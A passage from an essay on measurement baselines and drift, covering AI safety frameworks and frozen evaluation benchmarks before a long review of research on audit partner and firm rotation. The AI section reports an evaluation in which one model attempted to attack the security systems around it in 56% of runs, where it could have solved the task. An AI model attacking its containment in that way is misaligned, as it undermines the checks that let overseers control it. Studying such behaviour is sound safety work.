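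OpenAI added precautions as soon as it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the line, an approach worth copying. It could have waited for certainty, since words such as "many" and "well-protected" leave plenty of room for argument. Anthropic says it has also added precautions in ambiguous cases. A developer could make this a rule by stating in advance that serious doubt counts as a crossing, which would reduce the incentive to keep test results unclear.

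OpenAI is also revising its limits. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework now that models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Such a revision can tighten the rules, though the timing invites suspicion. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before certain major training runs continue. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was being held back until it met the company's safety standards.

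OpenAI's leaders have since proposed limits that all developers would share, which would address Anthropic's objection to acting alone. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the limits would rise as confidence in safety techniques grew, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce them. OpenAI favours basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. If the limits were based on perplexity alone, a developer could stay under them while its models became much more capable, just as a company can stay under 5% while hiding a loss.

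### Frozen tests for AI systems

Limits on capability are only as reliable as the measurements they are based on. To compare AI systems over time, researchers use a frozen test set, which keeps the problems and the scoring method the same for every model. Any difference in scores should then come from the models.

Developers often compare a new model with the last one rather than with a fixed baseline. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a test that gave models a very hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The improvement was so large that the choice of baseline hardly matters here. But suppose that a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and that each successor refuses one percentage point fewer. Each release would look about as safe as the one before, but after 15 releases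 the rate would be 75%. A developer would see the decline if it gave every model the same test and compared each new score with the oldest one.

Frozen tests become less useful over time, though. One cause is contamination, when test problems or answers get into a model's training data and the model can recall a solution instead of working it out. Another is saturation, when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better.

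SWE-bench Verified has had both problems. It contains 500 real problems from open-source software, and automated tests check the code changes a model makes to solve them. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved every problem correctly without having seen any of them might score only about 84%, and a higher score could reflect memory more than skill. In September Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed".

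OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known security flaws, and the company worried that Astra had seen the answers. OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and ran both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on it. Without the older model's results, the company could not have compared Astra's new score with past performance. A test with 20 problems is coarse, however, and these problems can also get into the next model's training data. A developer can prevent this by keeping the test secret, but then outsiders have to trust whoever holds it.

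Figures from a fixed test can also stop being directly comparable if someone changes how they are calculated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains a correction that METR made to its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

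Suppose the correction lowered the 320-minute figure by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, and a later model scored 400 minutes under the corrected method. Someone who compared 400 with the old 320 would see a 25% improvement, when the real improvement was 56%. METR was right to fix its method, but anyone who mixes the two series could miss more than half of the change.

Anthropic's policy uses both a fixed baseline and a rolling one. Its threshold for AI that speeds up research is a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Fixing the period is a good choice, because otherwise the baseline would rise with each year's faster progress. But the policy also lets the company consider marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If every developer adds only a little to the risk its competitors already create, all of them can justify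 going ahead while the total keeps growing. Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to state the overall risk as well, the same solution the SEC's staff chose for accounting errors.

### Changing a baseline without hiding drift

A baseline should change when the thing it measures has changed, as when a company buys a business whose customers pay more slowly. It should also change when the measurement turns out to be wrong or a test is no longer useful. Repeated alarms alone are not a good enough reason. A useful check is whether the argument for the change would persuade someone who didn't know if the new baseline would make the latest figures look better or worse.

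Carelessly resetting the baseline can keep even a good test from detecting drift. In the allowance example, suppose the allowance falls by 0.2 points a year and the auditor adopts the current figure as the new baseline every three years, restarting the CUSUM total at zero. The total climbs to 0.9 each time, just short of the limit. After 15 years the allowance is 2.0% and the alarm has never sounded. The same thing can happen when a new auditor takes the inherited figure as her baseline. If auditors rotate every five years and the allowance falls by 0.05 points a year, the total never exceeds 0.3. Rotation can therefore make a fixed baseline useless unless each auditor hands the original figure to the next.

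The SEC's staff faced a similar problem when they changed how companies measure errors. They let a company correct its accumulated errors in one adjustment, without restating earlier accounts, as long as it disclosed the nature and amount of each error, when and how it arose, and that the company had previously considered it immaterial.

An auditor can record a new baseline in much the same way. Suppose the allowance is 4.0% in year 5, and payment records show that customers have become more reliable and 4.4% would now be right. She should write down both baselines, the evidence for the change and who approved it. The approver should not be the manager whose figure is in question. Her note should also divide the 1.0-point fall since year 0 into the 0.6 points that the payment records justify and the 0.4 points that they don't. She can then recalculate the CUSUM total from when customers'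 behaviour changed, instead of setting it to zero, and report the old series next to the new one for a few years.

For AI tests, the equivalent is to run older models on the new test, or recalculate their scores with the new method, and to label every score with the test version used. This is possible only if developers keep their old models working. Where they can't, publishing results on both tests for a few years would at least let readers estimate how the two scales relate.

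Policies need fixed baselines too. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish each new version and log the differences from the previous one, and its board has to approve any change. Version 3.4, published in July 2026, was the fourth revision since February. Anthropic offers marked-up comparisons for several of the smaller updates but none for version 3.0, which the change log describes only as a comprehensive rewrite, with a link to an explanation. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, and the company was open about its reasons when it announced the change. But a log that compares each version with the one before still uses a rolling baseline. A table that set each commitment from 2023 beside its current wording would show the whole change, and Anthropic would only have to add a column when it revised the policy.

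## What happens when the audit partner changes

Partner rotation is a useful test of whether a fresh look improves audits, because the audit firm stays the same when one partner replaces another. If partners stop noticing problems as they get used to a client, audits should get worse during a partner's term and improve under the successor. If knowledge of the client matters more, the successor's first audit should be their worst.

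Until 2017, American companies did not have to name the partner who led their audit. Researchers studying earlier rotations had to find the names in other ways, so their samples differ greatly in size.

### The PCAOB's confidential records

*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) has by far the best data. It uses confidential PCAOB records on clients of the six largest American audit firms from 2008 to 2014. CPA Practice Advisor put the sample at 3,300 companies and 2,385 mandatory rotations, and the companies made up about 85% of the value of the American stock market. The records include each audit's lead partner, how long that partner had served, the hours the team worked and the fee the client paid.

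The researchers mostly compared each client with itself at different points in a partner's term. Simplified, the equation looks like this:

quality measure = client's usual level + effect of the year + effect of the audit firm's tenure + b × (partner's year in the term) + remainder

The equation includes the client's usual level because some companies always have messier accounts than others. The coefficient b is then the change in the measure with each extra year under the same partner. If scrutiny fades over the partner's term, discretionary accruals should grow and misstatements should become more common.

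Their 2017 working paper, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, lists the measures, which include accruals, restatements, a score for the risk of fraud, warnings about failing companies and weak controls, and the findings of inspectors from the PCAOB and from the audit firms themselves. Almost none changed with the partner's tenure. The exception was restatements, which companies announced more often in the two years after a rotation. With about ten measures, one could easily change by chance, but another research team found the same pattern with different data.

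The absence of a decline is strong evidence that the average audit does not get worse over five years, because the test was sensitive. In the working paper, the researchers calculated that they could have detected a change in discretionary accruals as small as 0.09% of a company's total assets per year of the term.

However, the accruals test isn't sensitive enough to rule out gradual drift. The test is designed to detect an effect that grows by 0.09% of assets every year, while the invented company trimmed its bad-debt allowance by only 0.04% of assets, the same amount each year. Even if every company in the sample had been trimming an allowance like this, the test would probably have missed it.

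The study also can't show what happens after year five, because American law removes the partner at that point. Gipper and colleagues concluded that the five-year limit is short enough, or American oversight strong enough, to prevent complacency. If the limit prevents it, lawmakers should keep the limit, but if oversight does, they could lengthen or drop it. Every company in the sample was under the same rule, so the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

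Five years may be too short to settle this. In the earlier model of knowledge and noticing, even with the faster loss of attention, detection is about 86% in both the fourth and fifth years and falls clearly only later, so evidence from longer terms is valuable. Carey and Simnett (2006) studied Australian audits from before the country limited partners' terms. They found that partners with more than seven years at a client were less likely to warn that a struggling company might fail, although unusual accruals were no more common. This supports keeping some limit on partners' terms, but the sample came from one country in the 1990s.

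### Hours, fees and shadowing

The results also give some reason to doubt that knowledge of the client matters most. In the invented model, newcomers had a large disadvantage in their first year. Gipper and colleagues found no such disadvantage in real audits, probably because audit firms work hard to offset it.

Gipper and colleagues found that audit hours rise and fees fall after a mandatory rotation, then hours fall and fees rise over the new partner's term. A new partner needs time to learn the client's business and may want to update the tests. She also has no relationship with the client yet, so she is poorly placed to ask for a higher fee, and the client can use the change to renegotiate. Fees dropped more where several audit firms competed for clients locally.

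Rotation therefore costs the audit firm money at first, which it recovers later. The client also seems to have the most bargaining power just when the partner's attention is freshest. That makes it a bad time for the partner to dispute a bad-debt allowance, for example, though audits don't seem to have been worse on average as a result.

By the end of their term, lead partners were working far fewer hours on the same client. The quality measures did not get worse, so most of the drop was probably due to efficiency rather than complacency. Clients also did not buy more non-audit services as the partner's tenure grew. An increase might have suggested that the relationship was becoming too comfortable.

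Audit firms also prepare for a rotation by having the incoming partner follow the outgoing one before taking over, a practice researchers call shadowing. At large and complex clients, the working paper found extra partner hours in the outgoing partner's final year and no jump in the new lead partner's hours afterwards. At smaller clients, the new partner did more of the learning after taking over.

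Shadowing the outgoing partner probably makes the new partner's first audit safer. But like any close handover, it can make her view less fresh, because she has already watched her predecessor accept the latest figures. Gipper thinks firms' efforts to smooth rotations are a likely reason for the lack of fresh-look benefits.

### Old errors and new ones

Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They identified partners from public letters between companies and the SEC, some of which listed the audit partner by name among those copied. They compared companies whose partner had changed with those whose partner had not. After a rotation, companies discovered and announced more restatements, but misstatements were about as frequent as before.

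These two results are easy to confuse. If a company overstates its profit in 2010 and 2011, and a new partner finds the error in her first audit in 2012, the misstatements are counted in 2010 and 2011, under the old partner, but the announcement is counted in 2012, under the new one. Announcements therefore show whether new partners uncover old errors, while misstatements show whether they let fewer new ones through. Accruals also describe the current accounts, so they may not show that a partner has corrected an old mistake.

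Both research teams found more restatement announcements after a rotation and no fall in misstatements. They differ mainly in emphasis. Laurion and colleagues considered this some evidence for a fresh look, while Gipper and colleagues called the evidence limited.

It's odd, though, that new partners would find more old errors without preventing more new ones. They may catch some errors their predecessors would have missed but miss others because they don't know the client. The improvement might also be too small to show up in misstatements, which are rare. Or the new partners may only find old errors a year or two before somebody else would have, which is still worth something to investors.

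The extra discoveries may come from longer audits rather than fresh eyes. Audit hours rise after a rotation, and a team that works longer should find more errors whoever leads it. Neither study rules out this explanation. If it is right, a company could get the same benefit by paying its existing team for a deeper audit every five years.

Laurion and colleagues also found an increase in deferred tax valuation allowances, which is more relevant to gradual drift. A company can often use past losses to reduce its future tax bills, and it records the expected saving as an asset. If it may not earn enough profit to use the losses, it records an allowance that reduces the asset. Like the bad-debt allowance, this one depends on a judgement about the future. The increase suggests that new partners pushed for more caution on an estimate their predecessors had accepted, but it doesn't show that the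 new figures were more accurate.

The sample is a weakness. Gipper and colleagues say studies of this kind use fairly small and selected samples, since the method only works for companies whose letters happened to name a partner.

Kuang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, found the least support for rotation. They identified 171 rotations by searching 1.3 million company filings from 2003 to 2019 for companies that said their partner had changed because of the five-year limit, and adding a few cases from SEC letters. They found no improvement afterwards and some evidence of more misstatements, particularly where the audit firm was itself fairly new to the client. This fits the argument from knowledge, because the new partner has few colleagues at such a firm who know what is normal for the client.

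The researchers were right to urge caution about this result. If 5% of accounts contain a misstatement, 171 audits will include eight or nine on average, and chance alone will often move that number by three. The study is too small to show that rotation does harm or to rule out that it does good.

### When everyone knows the date

Researchers prefer to study mandatory rotations rather than voluntary ones because the law sets the date, so a rotation isn't a reaction to trouble at the client. But everyone involved knows the date years in advance and can prepare for it.

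Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found signs in China that mandatory partner rotation improves audits (*Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*). They used data on audit adjustments, the changes auditors make to a company's draft accounts before publication. Adjustments were more frequent in the outgoing partner's last year before a mandatory rotation and in the incoming partner's first year.

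Audit adjustments are in some ways the best measure of a fresh look. An adjustment shows that the auditor found a problem and got the managers to correct it, the two parts of audit quality. Adjustments also reveal errors corrected before the accounts are published, which restatements can't. However, the number of adjustments depends partly on the quality of the draft accounts. If managers hand over sloppier drafts when they know a new partner is coming, adjustments will rise even if the auditor is no more careful.

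The increase in the final year is good evidence for Biggs's argument that an auditor tidies up the file before a successor reads it. The increase may also come from the successor starting to look early, as happens with shadowing in the United States. Either way, rotation would be improving audits before the partner changes.

If audits are better in both the last year of one partner's term and the first year of the next, a useful rotation rule could look useless. Suppose auditors correct 20 errors in every 100 audits in the middle years of a term, and 25 in those first and last years. A researcher who compares the year before a rotation with the year after would find 25 in both and conclude that rotation has no effect. Kuang and colleagues compared the one or two years on either side of each rotation, so their comparison is vulnerable to this problem. A straight line fitted to the whole term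 could also be flat, because the first and last years would be equally good.

The Chinese result may not apply to the United States, where investors sue audit firms more readily and inspectors visit the largest ones every year. If American partners are already careful throughout their terms, nearing the end of a term will make them only slightly more careful. The Chinese data also measure adjustments, while the American data measure restatements, so both results could be true even if rotation worked the same way in both countries.

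A known departure date can create another problem if a country limits the terms of both partners and audit firms. If a firm may stay nine years and a partner seven, a partner who takes over after seven years has only two left before the firm must leave. She would have little time to learn the client and little to gain from pleasing it. Italy has both limits, and *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (2025) examines how these short terms affect audits there.

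### How much of the audit changes

A new lead partner usually inherits the firm's methods, last year's file and most of the team. The managers and junior staff who test the receivables may be the same people as before. A fresh look from rotation therefore depends on one person seeing past the work of a team that is mostly unchanged.

If this inertia matters, larger changes to the team should have larger effects, and some evidence suggests they do. Gipper and colleagues found that the transition was more disruptive, and more likely to affect audit quality, when several members of the team were new to the client. In the working paper, companies were more likely to announce a restatement in the first year after both the lead partner and the reviewer had changed. But the researchers warned that firms may replace both people because a client is already in difficulty, which would lead to more restatements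 anyway. In *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, Federsel (2024) compared partner and firm changes in Europe and also suggests that gradual rotation within audit firms may limit a new partner's influence.

Replacing everyone at once is not obviously better, though. *The Effects of Staggered and Simultaneous Audit Partner Rotations on Audit Quality* (2025) examined audits signed by two partners, who could leave together or one at a time. It found partial support for higher audit quality when the partners left at different times than when neither left, which fits the earlier argument for staggering. "Partial support" usually means that some measures improved and others did not, so the finding is a reason to try staggering rather than to require it.

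### What an average can hide

People who favour rotation can reply that most audits are fine, so a new partner usually has nothing to find. If a few clients' audits are gradually drifting, rotation could be very valuable there and still barely change the average.

The size of the sample needed to detect such a benefit depends mostly on how rare drift is. Suppose that 5% of audited accounts contain a misstatement that someone later discovers, that some of these misstatements come from gradual drift, and that a new partner stops half of the drift. Suppose also that researchers have six ordinary audits to compare with each rotation, roughly the ratio in the PCAOB data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual 5% level of significance, they need about this many rotations:

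rotations needed = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) / 6 + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the misstatement rate without a new partner and p₂ is the rate with one. The last column assumes about 340 mandatory rotations a year, the average in the PCAOB data.

| Audits with drift under way | Misstatement rate with a new partner | Rotations needed | Years to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3% | about 730 | 2 |
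| 2% | 4% | about 3,600 | 11 |
| 1% | 4.5% | about 16,000 | 47 |
| 0.5% | 4.75% | about 67,000 | almost 200 |

With 2,385 rotations, Gipper and colleagues could have reliably detected this benefit only if drift was under way in at least 2.4% of audits. This estimate uses invented rates and ignores the refinements in their method, which might lower the figure somewhat. But if people discover only half of all misstatements, which is quite possible, the researchers would need about twice as many rotations.

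Nobody knows how common drift is, so the null result doesn't rule out a rare benefit. If the rate of drift were 1%, a new partner would prevent one misstatement in every 200 rotations. If that misstatement were as large as Carillion's £845 million write-down, preventing it would probably justify the extra hours on the other 199 audits.

However, an average can hide rare harms just as easily. A new partner who doesn't know the client might miss one extra misstatement in every 200 audits, and no study of this size would detect that either. The American data don't prove that rotation is useless, because they could hide a rare benefit, but that possibility isn't evidence that rotation works.

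Researchers could learn much more by studying only clients where drift is likely. They could pick companies whose bad-debt or tax allowances had moved in the same direction for four years in a row, then compare those that got a new partner with those that did not. If new partners cut the misstatement rate in this group from 25% to 15%, about 125 rotations would be enough to detect the difference. The researchers would have to choose the companies before looking at the results, and many of the allowances would have moved for good reasons. But this would test the claim people make for a fresh look, which is about accounts that have been getting worse rather than the average audit.

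In the working paper, about 38% of rotations came before the five-year limit. When the researchers found no ordinary reason for a change, such as a retirement or promotion, restatements and inspection findings were more common in the year before the change. They concluded that firms remove at least some lead partners when their audits are poor. But by then somebody has usually noticed the problem, so a firm that wanted to use early rotation against gradual drift would need an earlier warning, such as a cumulative-sum alarm on the client's main estimates.

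## What happens when the audit firm changes

When a company changes its audit firm, it gets a new partner, a new team and new methods. If a new partner achieves little because the rest of the audit stays the same, a new firm should achieve more, but it will also know less about the client. Requiring companies to change firms is worthwhile only if it improves audits enough, beyond what a new partner would achieve, to justify the extra cost. Most of the evidence comes from Europe, especially Italy, because few other countries have required companies to change firms.

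### Why voluntary changes mislead

Most studies of new audit firms come from countries where companies can change auditors whenever they like. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2013) reviews several American studies that found worse results in an audit firm's early years with a client. Carcello and Nagy (2004), for example, found that fraudulent accounts were more likely when the audit firm had served for three years or less.

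Companies often change auditors because something is already wrong. A company in financial difficulty may fall out with its auditor, or its managers may want someone less strict. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies are in trouble, and that 30% of these change auditors in a given year, compared with 5% of the healthy ones. Suppose also that 20% of troubled companies and 2% of healthy ones publish a material misstatement, whoever audits them. Then 9.2% of the companies that changed auditors will publish a misstatement, compared with 3.4% of those that didn't, even though changing auditors had no effect.

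A legal limit avoids this problem. Italy is a particularly useful case because most of its listed companies kept their audit firm for the full nine years the law allowed.

Other evidence on forced changes is weaker. Studies of the companies that lost Arthur Andersen in 2002 have reached different conclusions about whether their audits improved, and the new firms had an unusual reason to be careful because they saw Andersen's old work as a lawsuit risk. In Spain, Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues compared 1991 to 1994, when the nine-year limit was law, with 1995 to 2000 and found no clear change in audit quality. But the limit never forced a change of firm, so the study tests only whether the prospect of losing a client makes auditors stricter.

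In South Korea, Kim and Yi found less manipulation of profits after the regulator imposed new auditors on companies it considered likely to manipulate their accounts. Those companies presumably knew the regulator suspected them, which could have improved their behaviour by itself.

### Fees, hours and accounts in Italy

Until 2006, an Italian listed company appointed its audit firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice, after which it had to change firms. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Marra and colleagues, 2015) examined fees and hours around these forced changes. In its first year with a client, a new firm worked 17% more hours than normal but charged 16% less, so it earned about 28% less per hour. Its later fees more than made up for the discount. The outgoing firm charged 7% more than normal in its final year.

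The pattern suggests that firms bid low to win a client and recover the money later. This weakens the argument that rotation makes auditors more independent, because a new firm needs to keep the client long enough to earn back the discount. Under the old Italian rule, the client could decline to renew after three years.

However, outgoing firms did not cut their effort or do worse work in their final year. Opponents of rotation had predicted that they would, so this part of their case looks weak, at least in Italy.

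However, the same study found that the quality of reported profits was lower in the first three years after a change than later in the term. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta found a similar pattern among non-financial companies from 1985 to 2004. Accounts were more cautious in an audit firm's last three-year term than in its first two, both in their main test of working capital and in a test of how promptly companies reported losses.

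These results count against the idea that auditors stop noticing problems within a few years. In the earlier model of knowledge and noticing, detection is clearly better in the last three years of a nine-year term than in the first six only if attention fades slowly. Average detection is then 93% in the last three years and 84% in the first six. If attention fades at the faster rate, the averages are 79% and 80%.

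But cautious accounts aren't necessarily accurate, and the auditors may have become stricter because they could no longer hope for renewal, as Biggs predicted. The 2006 law offers a way to separate the two explanations, because it replaced the renewable terms with a single nine-year appointment. The late improvement should have disappeared if auditors had been holding back until their last renewal was safe, but continued if they had been learning.

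The most direct Italian evidence on bad audits comes from the stock market regulator, Consob, which suspends partners it suspects of failing to apply auditing standards properly. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta report that 58% of suspensions between 1992 and 2004 concerned auditors in their first three years with a client. If every company kept its firm for nine years, only a third of audits would fall in those years, and a suspension would be almost three times as likely in an early year as in a later one. Accountancy Age's *Study backs fears over auditor rotation* reported earlier research at Bocconi University in Milan that found the same problem in the first year alone.

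This evidence is better than accruals in one respect, because it reflects a regulator's view of the auditor's work. But Consob may have watched new auditors more closely. Some of the early audits may also have been of newly listed companies, whose accounts could be riskier for other reasons. For either reason, the true ratio could be well below three.

### Separating the new firm from the new partner

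Since 2006 Italy has limited the terms of both audit firms and their partners, so researchers can compare a change of firm with a change of partner alone. In *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality Under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020) studied 227 non-financial listed companies from 2006 to 2012. Their 1,100 yearly observations included 76 forced changes of firm and 74 forced changes of partner within the same firm. They left out years with voluntary changes.

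One of their measures uses working capital, which is roughly a company's stock and unpaid customer bills minus what it owes its suppliers. They predicted each year's figure from the previous year's figure and the growth in sales:

unexplained working capital = | this year's working capital − last year's × (this year's sales / last year's sales) |

They expressed the gap as a share of total assets and took a large one as a sign of manipulation. Then they fitted an equation that looks like this when simplified:

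unexplained working capital = company's usual level + effect of the year + a × (new partner) + b × (new firm) + remainder

A change of audit firm always brings a new partner, so it counts as both a firm change and a partner change. The coefficient b therefore measures only the effect of changing firms beyond the effect of changing partners.

| Period | Forced changes of firm | Effect of a new partner | Extra effect of a new firm |
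|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012, all years | 76 | Gap 36% smaller | Gap larger |
| 2006–2012, only the year of a change and the year before | – | Gap 33% smaller | No clear effect |
| 1993–2004, when only firms had to rotate | 63 | – | No clear effect, new partner included |

On two other measures, one based on accruals and one on customers' unpaid bills, a new partner reduced the gap by 26% and a new firm again added no clear benefit. In one partial exception, changes of firm before 2006 did seem to reduce unexplained working capital when the researchers combined the two periods in a single test. Horton and colleagues also report that Kwon, Lim and Simnett's results under South Korea's old limit resembled those of the Italian fee study.

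The large effect found for a new partner is less believable than the finding that a new firm adds nothing. The average gap was 10.1% of total assets, so a 36% reduction is about 3.6% of assets, but the gap at the median company was only 4.2%. One new person seems unlikely to have such an effect at a typical company, so a few extreme cases may be responsible. Gipper and colleagues could have detected a far smaller change among American partners, but they found none.

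The researchers also found that share prices followed reported profits more closely after a change of partner and less closely after a change of firm. This could mean that investors trusted the accounts more after a new partner took over and less after a new firm did. But the pattern disappeared when the researchers compared only the year of each change with the year before. In that comparison, share returns were 28 percentage points lower in the year the audit firm changed. A new auditor can hardly have caused such a large fall, so the comparison probably reflects something else. Of the 76 changes of firm, 31 happened in 2008, during the financial crisis, although the researchers adjusted for each year's average.

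Horton and colleagues offer another explanation, which is much more favorable to firm rotation. Perhaps Italian partners were more careful because they knew a rival firm would eventually take over and could expose their mistakes. A new partner would have a strong reason to correct old errors while the firm could still do so quietly. American partners don't face this threat, which would explain why changing them makes so little difference.

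The Italian data can't settle this, because Italy never had partner rotation without firm rotation. Most other EU countries had only partner rotation before 2016 and have had both since, so researchers could compare changes of partner under the two sets of rules. If the explanation is right, new partners should have become more effective once their firms also had to leave.

### Partners who inherit a short term

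Italy limits how long both partners and firms can audit a client, which can leave a partner with only two years before her firm must be replaced. Mazza and colleagues, in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found lower audit quality at clients whose partner had the shorter term. They had predicted this, reasoning that such a partner has few years to benefit from learning about the client, receives too little of her predecessor's unwritten knowledge, and faces too little scrutiny from her successor.

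If having little to gain from the client were enough to improve an audit, these partners would have done better work than average. Not knowing the client seems to have hurt their work more than having little to gain helped it. The comparison would be misleading, though, if audit firms tend to give these short terms to their less able partners.

Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by making the firm limit a multiple of the partner limit. The EU's standard limits of ten years for firms and seven for partners can leave the last partner with only three years. The Netherlands allows partners five years, which splits a firm's ten years into two equal terms.

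### What auditors write after a change

Auditors of European listed companies must now describe key audit matters in their public reports. They start with everything they discussed with the company's audit committee or board, narrow it down to the issues that needed significant attention, and report the most important of these as key audit matters. A typical matter might be the value of a business the company bought or the timing of its sales.

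Federsel used these disclosures to test whether new auditors take a fresh look. He analysed 6,103 yearly observations of non-financial companies in 29 European countries from 2018 to 2022, and counted how many matters were new, how many the auditor had kept from the year before and how many had been dropped. The list of matters changed considerably after a change of firm but only slightly after a change of partner. The result was the same for forced and voluntary changes. Federsel also cites a South African study by Duboisée de Ricquebourg and Maroun (2023) that found the same difference between changing firms and changing partners.

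This result and the Italian finding that a new firm adds nothing can both be true, because the studies measure different things. Suppose the invented company's old auditor always listed sales and stock as the key matters, and a new firm lists sales and the bad-debt allowance. Federsel's method counts one new matter and one that disappeared. If the new firm decides the allowance is right, the accounts stay the same, and a study of accruals finds no effect.

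If the new firm decides that the allowance is wrong, the working-capital measure can count the correction as a deterioration. Suppose the firm rejects the proposed 3.8% in year 6 and restores the original 5.0%. The previous year's allowance was 4.0%, so working capital falls by $1 million, or 0.2% of total assets, and all of this is unexplained. An ordinary year of drift produces a gap of only 0.04%. The correction looks five times worse because the measure compares each year with the one before and ignores the direction of the change.

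Horton and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their tests with the direction included. They found that new firms held down inflated profits in the earlier period, when Italy rotated only firms, but this effect reversed after 2006. So corrections of old drift probably don't explain why new firms looked no better in the later period.

Federsel's measure has the opposite weakness, because the list can change without any change in scrutiny. Two firms may describe the same concern under different headings. Some new matters are also about the change of auditor itself. In the Netherlands, de Jong, Hijink and in 't Veld (2020), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies*, found that auditors listed its being their first audit as a key matter in at least 17 first-year audits, or 23% of them. A count of new matters will include these unless the researcher removes them.

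Even so, a new firm probably looks at different parts of the accounts, since wording alone is unlikely to explain the whole effect. That is some support for a fresh look, and better support than studies of partner rotation have produced. It doesn't show whether the new firm finds more errors. Researchers could test that by following each new key matter for several years to see whether the company later corrected or wrote down that item more often than items auditors had listed all along.

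Federsel also found that the effect appeared only in the year of the change and that auditors added fewer new matters as their tenure grew. This could mean that auditors quickly settle into a routine, but they also have little reason to rewrite the list when a company's business stays much the same.

### First-year errors and discounts in the Netherlands

Many Dutch companies changed audit firms early because they expected a national limit of eight years, which the government later dropped in favour of the EU's ten-year limit. Of the 114 listed companies that de Jong and colleagues studied, 74 changed firms at least once in the financial years 2012 to 2016. Companies had some choice of timing under the law, but most of the changes were probably not reactions to trouble.

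The study's warning that errors are more likely in first-year audits is based on opinions, not a count of errors. It comes from a 2017 survey of auditors, companies, regulators and users of accounts. About 171 people answered the questions on first-year audits, and 57% of them agreed that the risk of deficiencies was higher in the first year, while 18% disagreed.

Auditors of listed companies, whom the rule inconveniences most, agreed less strongly than the other respondents, so the result doesn't just reflect their complaints. It still shows only what people in the business believe.

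The researchers also searched the companies' annual reports for seven possible signs of a stricter or more independent auditor, such as a qualified opinion or a delay in publishing the accounts. Only one sign, a profit warning or a write-down, was clearly related to the changes. Its odds were about two-thirds lower in the outgoing firm's last year. This could mean that outgoing auditors lose interest, which would contradict the Italian results. But the researchers tested seven signs in several kinds of year, and with that many tests, one is quite likely to look significant by chance.

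The fee data are firmer, and they show that discounts depend on the client:

| First year with a new firm | Change in audit fee: average | Change in audit fee: median |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the AEX index of the 25 largest | −9.4% | −6.6% |
| Other Dutch listed companies | +16.3% | +0.9% |

De Jong and colleagues attribute the discounts to the prestige of auditing a famous company. The law has barred Dutch auditors from selling other services to these clients since 2013, so they can't recover the money that way. The researchers worry that a firm paid a low fee will spend too few hours on an audit that needs extra time. The Italian figures are somewhat reassuring, since firms there worked longer in the first year despite the discount. But at one Dutch company, managers told a shareholders' meeting that they had used the change to cut the audit of subsidiaries to the legal minimum.

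Opinion in the Netherlands was still fairly favourable. About two-thirds of respondents wanted some limit on how long a firm can stay. 70% thought the EU's rules helped prevent auditors from becoming too familiar with clients, but only 39% thought the rules improved audits. Respondents seem to have valued independence for its own sake, or for the confidence it gives investors, even if they doubted it led to better accounts.

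Views elsewhere in the EU are more divided. The World Bank (2024) presented a study of the reform in which people disagreed about whether auditors had become more independent. Those who thought so credited both rotation and the new restrictions on selling other services. The EU introduced the two together, so it's hard to tell how much rotation contributed.

### Choosing from a few firms

The European Commission also hoped that rotation would give smaller audit firms a chance. The best test of this is in *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment*, which compares the companies that had to rotate with three groups that the change in the law didn't affect: unlisted European companies, companies in the United States, and companies in Italy, where rotation was already compulsory. These comparisons help rule out trends that would have changed the market anyway. The study found little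 or no reduction in concentration.

Less formal evidence is consistent with this. Gorry (2024), in *EU audit reform*, describes a Commission report on 2019 to 2021, which found that the main firms were still dominant and that this limited companies' choices. Thomadakis notes a significant decline in the number of auditors and audit firms. In the Netherlands, two smaller firms stopped auditing listed companies and similar clients in 2019, and a third announced that it would follow. Rotation didn't prevent these departures, though it may not have caused them.

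Rotation may even favour large firms, because it makes companies put their audits out to tender more often. Bidding is expensive, and a large firm can spread the cost over many bids. De Jong and colleagues add that smaller firms may lack the international network to audit a group with subsidiaries in many countries and may fear the legal liability.

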